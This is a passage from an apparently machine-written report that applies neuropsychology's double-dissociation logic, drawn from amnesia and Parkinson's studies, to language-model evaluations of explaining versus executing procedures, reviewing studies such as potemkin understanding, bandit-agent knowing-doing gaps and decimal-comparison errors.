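# Double dissociation methods for separating explaining from executing in language model evaluations

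## What is a double dissociation, and what did it show about memory?

A double dissociation is a pattern of results in which one subject does well on task A and badly on task B, while another subject does the reverse. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, have used this pattern since the 1950s to argue that two abilities depend on different systems. The same logic can help test whether a language model's capacity to explain a procedure is separate from its capacity to execute it. In this report, explaining means correctly stating, in words or code, how a procedure works, and executing means carrying it out on a given instance and reaching the right result.

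A user asks a model how long division works, and the model gives the steps correctly: divide, multiply, subtract, bring down the next digit, repeat. The user then asks for 86,415 divided by 37, and the model answers 2,345 remainder 20, when the quotient should be 2,335. These two results are not enough to show that the model has one ability and lacks another, because a model with a single, middling grasp of arithmetic could produce both if the explanation were easier to get right. The explanation could be easier because textbooks contain thousands of accounts of long division and probably not one instance of that particular problem.

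In a *single dissociation*, a subject or manipulation shows much more impairment on one task than on another. A *double dissociation* consists of two opposite single dissociations, with one subject or manipulation more impaired on task A and another more impaired on task B. The strong form is the *crossover double dissociation*, in which the first subject outperforms the second on task A and the second outperforms the first on task B. The scores below are invented percentages for a case where an unimpaired model would score 90 on both tests.

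| Pattern | Subject | Explaining | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single dissociation | Model A | 90 | 40 |
| Double dissociation without crossover | Model B | 90 | 60 |
| | Model C | 30 | 50 |
| Crossover double dissociation | Model D | 90 | 40 |
| | Model E | 40 | 90 |

Models B and C have opposite weaknesses, but B beats C on both tests. C might just have less than B of a single resource that both tasks need, if explaining holds up under a mild shortage but fails under a severe one. That explanation doesn't work for D and E, because each beats the other on one test. In *Double Dissociation* (2010), Davies credits this point to the psychologist Tim Shallice.

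Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955 while discussing lesions, or damage to part of a system. Damage to both temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. Teuber would not accept this as proof of a specifically visual function, since sight might just be more vulnerable than touch. Karl Lashley had reported a similar pattern in 1930. Destroying any 15 per cent or so of the cortex disrupted the habit of running a complex maze, while the habit of running a simpler one survived lesions of up to half the cortex, yet nobody would infer separate faculties for hard and easy mazes. Teuber therefore asked for a second lesion in a different place with the reverse effect. He thought this would be "conclusive proof", but that was too strong, as commentators were pointing out by 1968. Later cognitive neuropsychologists, as Davies notes,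 also dropped the requirement that the two lesions be in different places. They kept only the pattern of scores, so the idea can be applied to systems without brains, such as language models.

### H.M. and the two kinds of memory

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from a 27-year-old man, known in the literature as H.M., to control his epilepsy. H.M. had been having more than fifty major convulsions a year. After the operation he had one every two or three years, but he could no longer form lasting memories of most new facts and events.

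The rest of his intellect was fine. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) report in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* that his IQ was 104 shortly before the operation and 118 in 1962, when he scored 64 on the corresponding memory scale. After six months in a sheltered workshop, where he spent his weekdays mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard frames, he could not say what the job was or where he did it. He had still learned some things since the operation. He could draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow he had moved to afterward, and he knew that President Kennedy had been assassinated, but nothing about how.

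H.M. could also learn new skills. In 1962 Brenda Milner reported an experiment in which he traced the outline of a star while seeing only his hand, the pencil and the star in a mirror, which reverses left and right and makes the task hard at first. His times and errors fell within each day and across three days of practice, although he didn't remember the earlier sessions or even find the task familiar. In later experiments, H.M. started out worse than healthy comparison subjects on motor tasks but kept improving, and he still had the mirror-tracing skill nearly a year later. Other people with amnesia can learn motor skills too. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 of them on rotor pursuit, a task that involves keeping a stylus on a moving target, and all 28 learned it normally.

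In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire extended the idea beyond motor skill. Their amnesic patients learned to read mirror-reversed words as fast as other people did and kept the skill for months, though they remembered the words and the sessions poorly. Cohen and Squire distinguished declarative from procedural memory, a distinction that has organised the field since. *Declarative memory* is memory for facts and events that a person can consciously recall and report. *Procedural memory* improves a person's performance without their needing to recall or report what they learned.

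All of this is still a single dissociation. Each patient lost the same ability and kept the same ability, so 28 patients are no stronger evidence on this point than one. A sceptic can still argue that learning a skill is less demanding for a damaged memory than recalling a conversation.

H.M.'s short-term memory also shows why the reverse case matters. He could repeat six digits, which fit the accepted model of the 1960s. In that model, new information passed through a short-term store to reach the long-term one, so a person could lose the second stage and keep the first, but not the reverse. Then Elizabeth Warrington found K.F., a man with a head injury who, given two digits, could repeat only the first, yet had a normal ability to commit new material to long-term memory. Shallice, by his own account, told her that this was "theoretically impossible". The finding was true, and researchers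 had to abandon the model. The long division case is a one-way dissociation like H.M.'s. If executing requires everything that explaining requires and more, it is unsurprising that a model can explain long division but not execute it, and only the reverse case would be a surprise.

For declarative and procedural memory, the reverse case would be somebody who remembers the practice sessions perfectly well and gets nothing out of them.

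### The weather prediction task

Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, found such people among patients with Parkinson's disease. The disease destroys cells that supply dopamine to the neostriatum (the caudate nucleus and the putamen, deep in the brain) but does comparatively little damage to the medial temporal lobes, at least in patients without dementia. The researchers gave the same learning task to these patients and to patients with amnesia.

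In the task, the subject predicts the weather from cards. On each trial, one, two or three cards appear on a screen, from a set of four that bear circles, diamonds, squares or triangles, and the subject presses a key for sun or rain. A tone and a smiling or frowning face then give feedback. The four cards are associated with sun 75, 56, 44 and 25 per cent of the time, so remembering what happened the last time the same combination appeared is a poor guide, and the subject must learn the odds over dozens of trials to improve. These details come from *Dissociations Within Nondeclarative Memory in Huntington's Disease* (Knowlton, Swerdlow and colleagues, 1996), a companion study of another disorder that attacks the neostriatum. The study counted an answer as correct if it matched the likelier outcome for that combination of cards, regardless of the weather the program delivered, so guessing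 earns 50 per cent. After 150 trials, the subject answered eight multiple-choice questions about the appearance of the cues, the feedback, the screen layout and the procedure. Each question had four options, so guessing earns 25 per cent.

Knowlton and colleagues report that patients with Parkinson's disease failed to learn the forecasting task, although their memory of the session was normal. The amnesic patients learned the task normally but had severely impaired memory of the session. Patients with frontal lobe damage, whom the same team also tested, did satisfactorily at forecasting, so brain damage in general does not explain the Parkinson's group's failure. The Parkinson's and amnesic results fit the crossover form in the table above, because each group did better than the other on one of the two measures.

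The companion study shows how easily a double dissociation can fail to appear. Its 12 healthy subjects improved from chance to about 70 per cent. Its 13 patients with Huntington's disease were still at chance in the final 50 trials, whereas amnesic patients in an earlier experiment had reached nearly 70 per cent within the first 50. That half of the dissociation is clear, but Huntington's disease damages more than the neostriatum, and the patients also did worse than the healthy group on the questionnaire. They scored 51.9 per cent, against 37.5 for the eight amnesic patients in the earlier experiment. The difference was in the right direction but too small to be reliable in groups of that size. Knowlton and colleagues say that they did not get a complete double dissociation.

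The team then ran a control that evaluators of models might copy. The patients' poor scores on both tests could have meant that they were bad at anything hard, so the team gave ten patients, eight of them from the first experiment, another demanding task that amnesic people perform normally. They studied example strings of letters, then judged whether new strings obeyed the same hidden grammar. The patients scored 60.2 per cent and the healthy subjects 63.2 per cent, a difference that was not significant. This result countered the explanation that the patients were bad at anything hard. It also meant that the two tasks amnesic people perform normally did not depend on the same brain structures, even though normal performance in amnesia is the usual test for nondeclarative learning.

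### Objections and replies

Part of the objection to the 1996 result is that Parkinson's disease may impair learning from feedback but not learning by observation. The forecasters learned by guessing and being corrected, but they picked up the answers to the questionnaire just by looking at the screen, so the split may be between two ways of acquiring knowledge. Shohamy, Myers and colleagues (2004), in *Cortico-striatal contributions to feedback-based learning*, tested this with a Mr Potato Head toy whose hat, moustache, glasses and bow tie predicted, with fixed odds, whether he wanted vanilla or chocolate ice cream. Thirteen patients learned by guessing and hearing whether they were right. Fifteen others watched Mr Potato Head holding the ice cream he preferred, and guessed only in a test afterwards. The patients were impaired in the guessing version but not in the watching version. The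 odds were the same in both, so the probabilistic nature of the task can't explain the impairment, although Knowlton's team had assumed it did. The double dissociation in their scores still stands, but the impaired ability is now identified as learning from feedback.

Healthy people may not do the task procedurally at all, which I think is the more serious problem for anyone who wants to reuse it.

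In 2002 Mark Gluck, Daphna Shohamy and Catherine Myers compared each person's answers with four idealised strategies. They concluded that most people, especially in the first 100 trials, learn what each card means when it appears alone and guess the rest of the time. Under the original task's odds, someone who knows all four single-card answers and guesses otherwise will score about 75 per cent, and someone who follows one of the two strongest cards and ignores the other three will score about 87. Both scores are higher than the 70 per cent that healthy subjects reach, and both rules are short enough to write down.

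Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex (2022), in *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?*, point out that fitting strategies this way cannot exclude the alternatives. They instead examined how 22 young adults responded to every combination of cues. Most relied mainly on the two strong cues and used the weak ones only secondarily, and it was impossible to tell from the overall score which mental processes were involved. Price (2005), in *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, found that accuracy on the weather task correlated with awareness of its structure, skill at testing hypotheses and working memory capacity, all of which seem declarative. Healthy older adults also did poorly on the task.

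The results from people with amnesia count against this objection. If the task depended on declarative memory, they should fail it, but early in training they don't. This evidence is weaker if a rule as short as "follow the triangles" can survive in short-term memory, which amnesia spares, for the few minutes that 50 trials take. Later in training they fall behind, as Shohamy (2009) recounts, presumably because healthy people have by then worked something out and remembered it. Kalra (2025), in *Asking the right questions*, describes the opposite order, with an early deficit that later disappears, but that does not fit what Knowlton's team reported.

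Other replies come from experiments on healthy people. Kalra reviews work by Karin Foerde and colleagues, who gave their subjects a distracting second task during training. The distraction reduced the subjects' declarative knowledge of which card went with which weather, but not their forecasting accuracy or the activity in their striatum. Li, Fu and colleagues (2016), in *Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning Systems*, cut the training time per trial from 7 seconds to 3. Accuracy dropped when people studied the cards and the weather together but not when they learned from feedback, although explicit knowledge got worse in both versions. So people can improve at forecasting without relying on knowledge they can report. The percentage correct doesn't show whether a given person is doing this on a given day.

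A more radical alternative is that people have only one learning system, which amnesia slows down. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* recounts simulations by David Shanks and colleagues that reproduce amnesic performance just by lowering the learning rate. The lower rate is insufficient to store a one-off event but sufficient to tune a skill over many trials. This explains H.M. well, but it is a weaker explanation of the Parkinson's patients, who could store the one-off event but could not tune the skill.

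### The Tower of Hanoi

Researchers initially had a good argument for calling the weather task procedural. The argument for the Tower of Hanoi was weaker, which makes its history more instructive.

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of discs on the first peg, ordered by size with the largest at the bottom. The player must rebuild the stack on the last peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The solution is recursive. To move *n* discs, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the last peg, then moves the *n* − 1 on top of it. If T(*n*) is the smallest number of moves, then T(*n*) = 2T(*n* − 1) + 1, and since one disc takes one move, T(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three discs take 7 moves, five take 31, and twenty take 1,048,575, but the explanation is three steps long for any number of discs.

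In the early 1980s Cohen and Suzanne Corkin reported that H.M. got better at the puzzle with practice, and it became a standard measure of procedural learning for cognitive skills, as mirror tracing was for motor skills. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome*, a review, describes a 1985 experiment by Nelson Butters and colleagues that used the five-disc version. Six amnesic patients, five of whom had Korsakoff's syndrome (a memory disorder that usually follows heavy drinking and malnutrition), did not improve as healthy people did, and neither did 15 patients with Huntington's disease. Hélène Beaunieux and colleagues later found normal learning in a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, but they used three discs. The five-disc version may have been too hard to reveal preserved learning, or the three-disc version may be so short that a person hardly needs to remember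 anything between attempts.

A study of how one patient solved the Tower of Hanoi discredited it as a test of procedural memory. In *The Assessment of Cognitive Procedural Learning in Amnesia*, Winter, Broman and colleagues (2001) studied M.S., an amnesic man with damage to the hippocampus, the part of the medial temporal lobe most closely tied to declarative memory. He improved normally within a day's session but poorly from one day to the next, as one would expect of someone who works out a solution and then forgets it. He later solved the puzzle by spontaneously using a piece of declarative knowledge, the odd–even rule, in which the first move depends on whether the number of discs is odd or even. Winter and colleagues concluded that no task that can be solved by a rule or algorithm is suitable for assessing procedural learning. In the same year, Xu and Corkin reported that H.M. and another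 severely amnesic patient could not learn the puzzle.

For twenty years, many researchers had treated the Tower as procedural because it looked like a skill and an early report fitted that view. But calling a task procedural does not make it procedural, just as describing a benchmark as a test of executing does not make it one.

### From patients to models

The rule that Winter and colleagues proposed would exclude nearly every task worth giving a language model, including long division. It need not apply to models, because the question about them is different. In the memory experiments, the declarative measure was mostly memory of a training episode. Knowlton's questionnaire covered the screen, the cues and the feedback, but not what the triangles meant for the weather or how to combine two cards that pointed to opposite outcomes. A patient with Parkinson's disease could therefore answer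 all eight questions correctly with no idea how to forecast. An amnesic patient could, in principle, state a good forecasting rule despite getting every question wrong. The equivalent for a model would be to ask which documents it saw in training, and a model may answer that very badly yet explain long division flawlessly.

People with amnesia can keep their knowledge about how to do something even when they lose other facts. Emma Gregory and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory*, studied L.S.J., who had been skilled in art, music, flying and driving. She had lost a great deal of factual knowledge, including which companies logos belonged to and who had painted famous works, but she kept her declarative knowledge about performing the four skills. In the weather literature, the closest thing to a test of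 explaining is probably a side result of the 2002 strategy study, which found that the strategies people said they had used did not always match the ones that best fitted their answers.

A model evaluation can borrow the form of this argument, which requires two tasks and two opposite deficits, with a crossover if possible. It can also borrow the practice of checking how a subject reached its answers before naming the ability behind them. It can't assume that a model has a neostriatum or conscious recollection, or that explaining is the same thing as declarative memory. Both tests have to cover the same procedure, with the model explaining how it works in one and carrying it out in the other.

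## Do language models explain procedures they cannot carry out?

Since 2025, several teams have reported language models that state something correctly and then apply it incorrectly. Some teams asked for a definition, others asked for a calculation or a diagnosis, and one decoded the model's internal activity. Only part of this evidence concerns explaining a procedure, so the answer depends heavily on what each team accepted as an explanation.

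### Defining a concept and using it

GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write in that scheme, it supplied words that did not rhyme, and when asked about them, it correctly said they didn't. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to introduce the term *potemkin*, after the sham Potemkin villages.

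"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that exams can test whether people understand a concept because people misunderstand it in a few predictable ways. For example, somebody who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A short list of good questions can therefore rule out all the misunderstandings that people have. But a language model may have misunderstandings that no person has, in which case it can pass the exam without understanding the concept.

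The team tested seven models, all released in 2024 or early 2025, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first defined every concept. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2 per cent. The models then used the concepts in three tasks. They classified examples as true instances or not. They generated examples under set constraints, such as a game in which particular players have strictly dominant strategies. They also edited examples so that they became instances or stopped being instances, for example by filling the gap in a haiku. The failure rates cover only concepts that the model had defined correctly.

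Those rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing, but the first number is on a different scale from the other two. Classifying is a yes-or-no task, so a model that guesses will get about half the answers right. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for this task so that guessing would score 1. A score of 0.55 therefore means the models got about 27 per cent of the answers wrong. Classifying has the highest published figure of the three tasks but the lowest raw error rate.

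| Model | Classifying, as published | Classifying, raw errors | Generating, errors | Editing, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
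| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

These are still a lot of errors for models that can nearly always define the concept, but it is hard to know how many a person would make. Mancoridis and colleagues answer the worry that the tasks were just hard by giving examples of errors that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make. That works for the rhymes but less well for the psychological biases, where the examples to classify were 40 posts from the Reddit forum AmIOverreacting, labelled by behavioural scientists. A person could define the sunk cost fallacy perfectly and still disagree with the experts about whether a stranger's post shows it, so some of the gap may exist because classifying posts is harder than defining the concept.

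Not every definition explains a procedure. The definition of a Shakespearean sonnet is close to a set of instructions, and the definition of Pareto optimality gives a check a reader can carry out, but the definition of an analogy contains no steps. The overall rates mix concepts of both kinds.

The same team ran a second test in which a model produced an instance or a non-instance of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged whether its product was an instance. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained to reason at length before answering, did so only 2 per cent of the time, yet it failed 39 per cent of the generating tasks and 52 per cent of the editing tasks. GPT-4o's rhyme looks like a slip that the model can detect afterwards, whereas R1 seems to apply a wrong idea of the concept consistently, even while defining it correctly.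 A single failure rate does not distinguish these two kinds of error, which would presumably need different remedies.

### Working out the right choice and making another

Researchers who study models as agents, which take actions and see the results, call a similar failure the *knowing-doing gap*, the difference between what a model can state about a task and what it does when it has to act. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap in Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model Google released in 2024, on a task where it had to choose among slot machines.

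The model faced a row of coloured buttons. Each press paid a random amount around that button's average, which the model didn't know, and the goal was to collect as much as possible. A standard solution is the upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB. It scores each button by adding its average payout so far to a bonus that shrinks as the player presses that button more often, and it always picks the button with the highest score. The bonus makes the player keep trying buttons that might be good.

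Schmied and colleagues had the model write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and then act on them, in 64 games of 50 steps. They counted a calculation as correct if it put the same button on top as the real algorithm did, and 87 per cent of the calculations passed. Even then, the model pressed the top button only 21 per cent of the time. In 58 per cent of cases it made the "greedy" choice, defined as the button with the highest score among those it had already tried. The remaining fifth or so were other buttons. (The paper's introduction gives 64 per cent for the greedy share, so the exact split is uncertain.)

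Under these definitions, the greedy choice and the best choice can differ only when the algorithm calls for a button that the model has never pressed. The 58 per cent therefore represent only one kind of failure, in which the model stuck with familiar buttons when it should have tried a new one. Other results in the paper fit this reading. In games with ten buttons, the 27B model tried only six or seven in 50 steps. When the researchers had every button tried once at the start, the same model came close to UCB's performance, so it could evidently choose sensibly among options it had seen.

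The slot-machine result is also hard to divide into explaining and executing. Writing out the algorithm is explaining, but calculating the scores is most of the execution. The model did both, then failed to press the button its scores indicated. *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in models, especially small ones, that search scientific papers for answers. A model may correctly work out that the answer is probably in a different section and then repeat the same search.

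The slot-machine game has a known best move at every step. In messier tasks, an agent that does badly may have misread the situation, or it may have read it correctly and acted badly. The final score combines both kinds of error. Comparing the agent with an ideal player doesn't separate them if the ideal player can see things the agent can't.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) uses a reference policy that sees only what the agent sees. The agent manages stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Demand can shift, a supplier can fail, freight rates can spike, the port can become congested, batches can be defective and a canal can close. The agent sees only noisy signs of these conditions on a weekly dashboard, then places an order and writes down its reasons. GPT-5-mini reads those reasons and marks which problems the agent named.

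The reference policy is a program that reads the same dashboard. It works out exact probabilities for each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the cheapest action from a short menu. A second program sets the floor by topping up stock to a fixed level every week and ignoring all the warning signs. An agent's skill is the share of the difference between the two that it recovers:

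skill = (floor cost − agent cost) / (floor cost − reference cost)

In one scenario, the floor cost $9,101, the reference policy cost $6,932, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Its skill score was therefore 562/2,169, or 0.26. An agent that spends more than the floor gets a negative score.

Deb and Krishnan ran four models on 50 scenarios, finishing in July 2026.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average delay (weeks) | Skill |
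|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 |

The four models noticed disruptions about equally well, but the disruptions cost them very different amounts. Two of the models would have done better overall by ignoring the warning signs. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly diagnosed a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It then locked in freight rates for four weeks, flew in emergency stock and ordered 80 more units, even though customers were buying about 20 a week and 117 were already on the way. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in a run with a blocked port. It diagnosed the blockage and had no stock left, but it declined to order more because 104 units were in transit, even though those units were stuck behind the blockage.

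This is the best evidence so far that recent models can fail after a correct diagnosis. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the failures lie mainly in acting, but this conclusion is weaker because the reference policy has the true probabilities that each problem will start and continue, whereas the models get only a description in words. An agent that correctly identifies a canal closure may still overspend because it doesn't know how long closures usually last.

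The paper's other measure, the share of correctly diagnosed problem weeks in which the agent still ran out of stock, needs even more careful interpretation. Claude Sonnet 5 ran out in 34 per cent of the problem weeks it diagnosed correctly but in only 19 per cent of those it failed to diagnose, and the other three models show the same pattern. Deb and Krishnan point out that the worst weeks are both the easiest to notice and the hardest to get through without running out.

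Naming a blocked port is also different from explaining how to manage stock during a blockage. The grader checked only which problems the models named, and nobody asked them for a good ordering policy. If asked, Claude might have given the wrong policy, in which case its explanation and its execution would have agreed.

### Beliefs inside the model

A model's written reasons can leave out information it has, so another approach is to look for that information in its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025. The model had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid shown to it as text. It made 3,194 decisions over 200 runs.

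Their measure combines two estimates. The first is the model's belief about its situation. The researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that read activations, to predict the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. This gives a probability *q*(*s*) for each possible state *s*. The second is how much the model favours each outcome, which they inferred from the moves it actually made. Call *g*(*s*, *b*) the inferred value of wherever move *b* leads from state *s*. The expected value of a move is then *E*(*b*) = Σₛ *q*(*s*) · *g*(*s*, *b*), and the *belief-action gap* for the chosen move *a* is

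*R* = max over all moves *b* of *E*(*b*) − *E*(*a*).

The gap is the expected value that the model loses by not making the best move given its own belief. Suppose the probes give an 80 per cent chance that the model is on one square and a 20 per cent chance that it is on another. Going up is worth 2 from the first square and 0 from the second, while going left is worth 1 from either. The expected value is 1.6 for going up and 1 for going left, so a model that goes left has a gap of 0.6.

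When the researchers forced gpt-oss-20b to move before reasoning, the average gap was 0.467. After reasoning it was 0.268, as the model's moves became more consistent with the belief that the probes decoded. That belief also became vaguer. In states held out of their training, the probes identified the exact square 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards, which suggests that reasoning did not help by giving the model a clearer idea of where it was.

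The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Okcu and colleagues fitted separate value estimates before and after reasoning. In a held-out test, the estimate from before reasoning predicted only 29.2 per cent of the model's moves, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. The estimate from after reasoning predicted 45.2 per cent. The gap between 0.467 and 0.268 is therefore rough, because it depends on a weak estimate of the model's preferences and the two figures come from different measures.

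The team's direct questions are easier to interpret. The team gives three examples in which the model correctly reported a wall in the direction it had chosen and walked into it anyway. They also tracked the model's preferred move during its reasoning and found 161 switches from a good move to a bad one. In 66 of these, all six of the model's reports about its current situation stayed correct.

They then tried to change the model's choice. Adding a sentence to its reasoning that called its second-favourite move correct switched its preference every time if the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70 per cent, and 62.5 per cent of the time if that probability was 95 per cent or more. Editing the activations had little effect. The researchers chose a stretch of up to 12 reasoning tokens (the word fragments the model processes) from which they could predict fairly well how settled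 the decision was. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as adding a random pattern of equal size. Replacing the whole stretch with activations from another decision worked in at most 20.8 per cent of cases.

Okcu and colleagues note that other edits might work. Still, their result is a problem for treating decoded information as the model's knowledge, because a probe can find information that the model never uses to choose a move. A large belief-action gap could mean that the model doesn't use knowledge it has, or that the probe has found information that was never available to the part of the computation that chooses the move.

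### Is the gap built into the architecture?

Zhang (2025) argues in *Comprehension Without Competence* that models explain procedures they can't reliably execute because of how transformers, the networks behind today's language models, work and learn. If so, the gap should persist in all model families and at all sizes until somebody changes the architecture. Zhang calls this gap "computational split-brain syndrome".

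In the lead example, models were asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 was larger and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21. GPT-4o also chose 9.11 and mentioned software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Both models gave correct general instructions for comparing decimals. This tests explaining against executing better than an example involving a slot machine or a warehouse, because the instructions and the question concern the same short procedure. But Claude Sonnet 4 compared the same two numbers correctly when it used them as a teaching example. Its success in one setting and failure in another is hard to reconcile with the idea that its architecture makes reliable execution impossible.

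Zhang's argument has three parts. The first is that a model learns one averaged representation of a token from all the contexts in which it appears, so numbers carry irrelevant associations. LLaMA2-7B-chat, a 2023 model, completed "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", but completed "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal". Distances between the model's representations of numbers also did not follow numerical order. However, these are representations of tokens before the model has processed them in context. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), probes of later internal states compared numbers much more accurately than the models did in their own answers, even for large numbers. These later states therefore contain information about size, at least in a form that a probe can use, though the models still struggle when two numbers are very close.

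The second part concerns calculation. When a transformer is given 43 × 78, its attention layers can only mix information from the input tokens, so its feed-forward layers must produce the answer, 3,354. Zhang argues that these layers can't multiply exactly, because they compute functions made of straight-line pieces, and that training therefore fills them with memorised patterns. Even if this were right, it wouldn't explain the lead example, because comparing two decimals takes a subtraction and a check of the sign, which such functions can do exactly.

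Zhang also appeals to complexity theory, but the argument contains a mistake. A fixed-depth transformer working in a single pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve if its gates can take majority votes. Multiplying whole numbers is known to be in this class, but Zhang places it outside. A model may well fail to learn multiplication, but this theorem doesn't show that it must.

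The third part, which matters most here, is that models learn to predict the next token, and nothing in that objective ties explaining multiplication to doing it. To support this, Zhang fed LLaMA2-7B-chat 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: instructions, equations, and short word problems with their answers. The instructions formed separate clusters in the model's internal representations. The word problems lay closer to the equations, which counts against the simplest objection, that the model merely separated prose from symbols. But the equations and word problems both contained the answer, while the instructions described a method, so the texts differed in content as well as in role. Two sentences can also have different representations and still be processed by the same mechanisms.

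Zhang's prediction about future models is easier to check, and newer models get the lead example right. In Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, a poll on an AI vendor's website, all four models answered no, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. In another poll, Opper got the right answer from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6 correctly compared 9.8 and 9.11 in a Japanese version, Opper's *「9.8は9.11より小さい」は正しいですか?*. Each model gave only one answer, so the polls can't show how often any of them would fail, but they show that the error is no longer typical. *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a review from August 2026, still lists it among the most pervasive failures and attributes it to how models split numbers into tokens, which is out of date as an account of current models.

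Even the older models were less consistent than Zhang's example suggests. 16x Eval, a blog from a company that makes evaluation tools, reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered the decimal question correctly. When asked which *version* was bigger, 9.9 or 9.11, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly chose 9.9 and justified it with decimal arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 9.11, but its explanation mistakenly treated the version number as a decimal. This is a small hint of the reverse pattern, a correct result with a bad explanation.

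Answers from two small transformers, both based on the Qwen2.5 family, are more direct evidence against a purely architectural cause. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* reproduces an answer in which Qwen2.5-7B (2025) compared 9.11 with 9.8, noted that the whole numbers were equal, and chose 9.11 because 11 is greater than 8. In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (2025), a model about a fifth of the size trained on examples of long reasoning, compared 8.11 with 8.9, rewrote 0.9 as 0.90 and got the right result. These are single examples, but they suggest that training can fix this failure without a new architecture. The 7B model also stated a faulty procedure, without the step that pads 0.8 to 0.80, and then followed it, so its answer isn't really a case of explaining without executing.

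Zhang limits the analysis to models without tools or "explicit reasoning scaffolds", and many newer models reason before they answer, so their success doesn't refute a claim about what a transformer can do in a single pass. But that claim is much narrower than one about language models in general. Zhang also predicts that the separation between instruction and execution will persist in reasoning models, though on decimals, at least, the answers no longer show any sign of it.

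*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) describes a test of 15 models on 55,000 arithmetic examples in which the prompt supplied the procedure, so the models didn't have to remember it. They did worse as the procedures got longer and when a step needed results from much earlier. Many failures involved missing answers or skipped steps, so bad arithmetic probably wasn't the only problem. Models can therefore fail to follow a procedure even when the prompt contains it. This fits Zhang's view, but it also fits the view that models run out of room or lose their place, which could also explain their trouble with the Tower of Hanoi.

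### Why these are all single dissociations

In all these studies, the models did well on the stand-in for explanation and badly on the task that followed. As with the amnesic patients, finding more models with this pattern wouldn't show that two separate abilities are involved, because executing may just demand more of the same ability than explaining does.

STOCKTAKE comes closest to a crossover, where two models are better at diagnosis but worse at action than the other two. The two models with negative skill named problems slightly sooner, with an average delay of 0.32 weeks against 0.40 and 0.42 for the others. But the difference is less than a day, and Deb and Krishnan calculated it only from problems that the models eventually named. The two quicker models also missed slightly more problems altogether, so there is no crossover in the share of problems named.

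The potemkin study could hardly have found a double dissociation because of its design. Models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time, which left little room for one model to be much better than another at defining. The failure rates also exclude every concept that a model defined wrongly. This removes about 13 of the 224 combinations of model and concept, the only ones in which a model could have failed to define a concept and then used it correctly.

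## Can a model carry out a procedure it cannot describe?

The studies of explaining without executing supply half of a double dissociation. The other half would be a model that executes a procedure reliably but can't explain it, meaning that it can't state any correct method for the task. Two other failures are easy to mistake for this one. A model may state a correct method that isn't the one it used, or it may have acquired a habit in training, such as always taking the riskier bet, and leave it out when asked. Both are failures of *self-report*, and a model that makes them may still be able to explain how to do the task.

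To show that a system can execute a procedure without being able to explain it, we need a system that can explain other things. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify because it can add but can't take the explaining test at all.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

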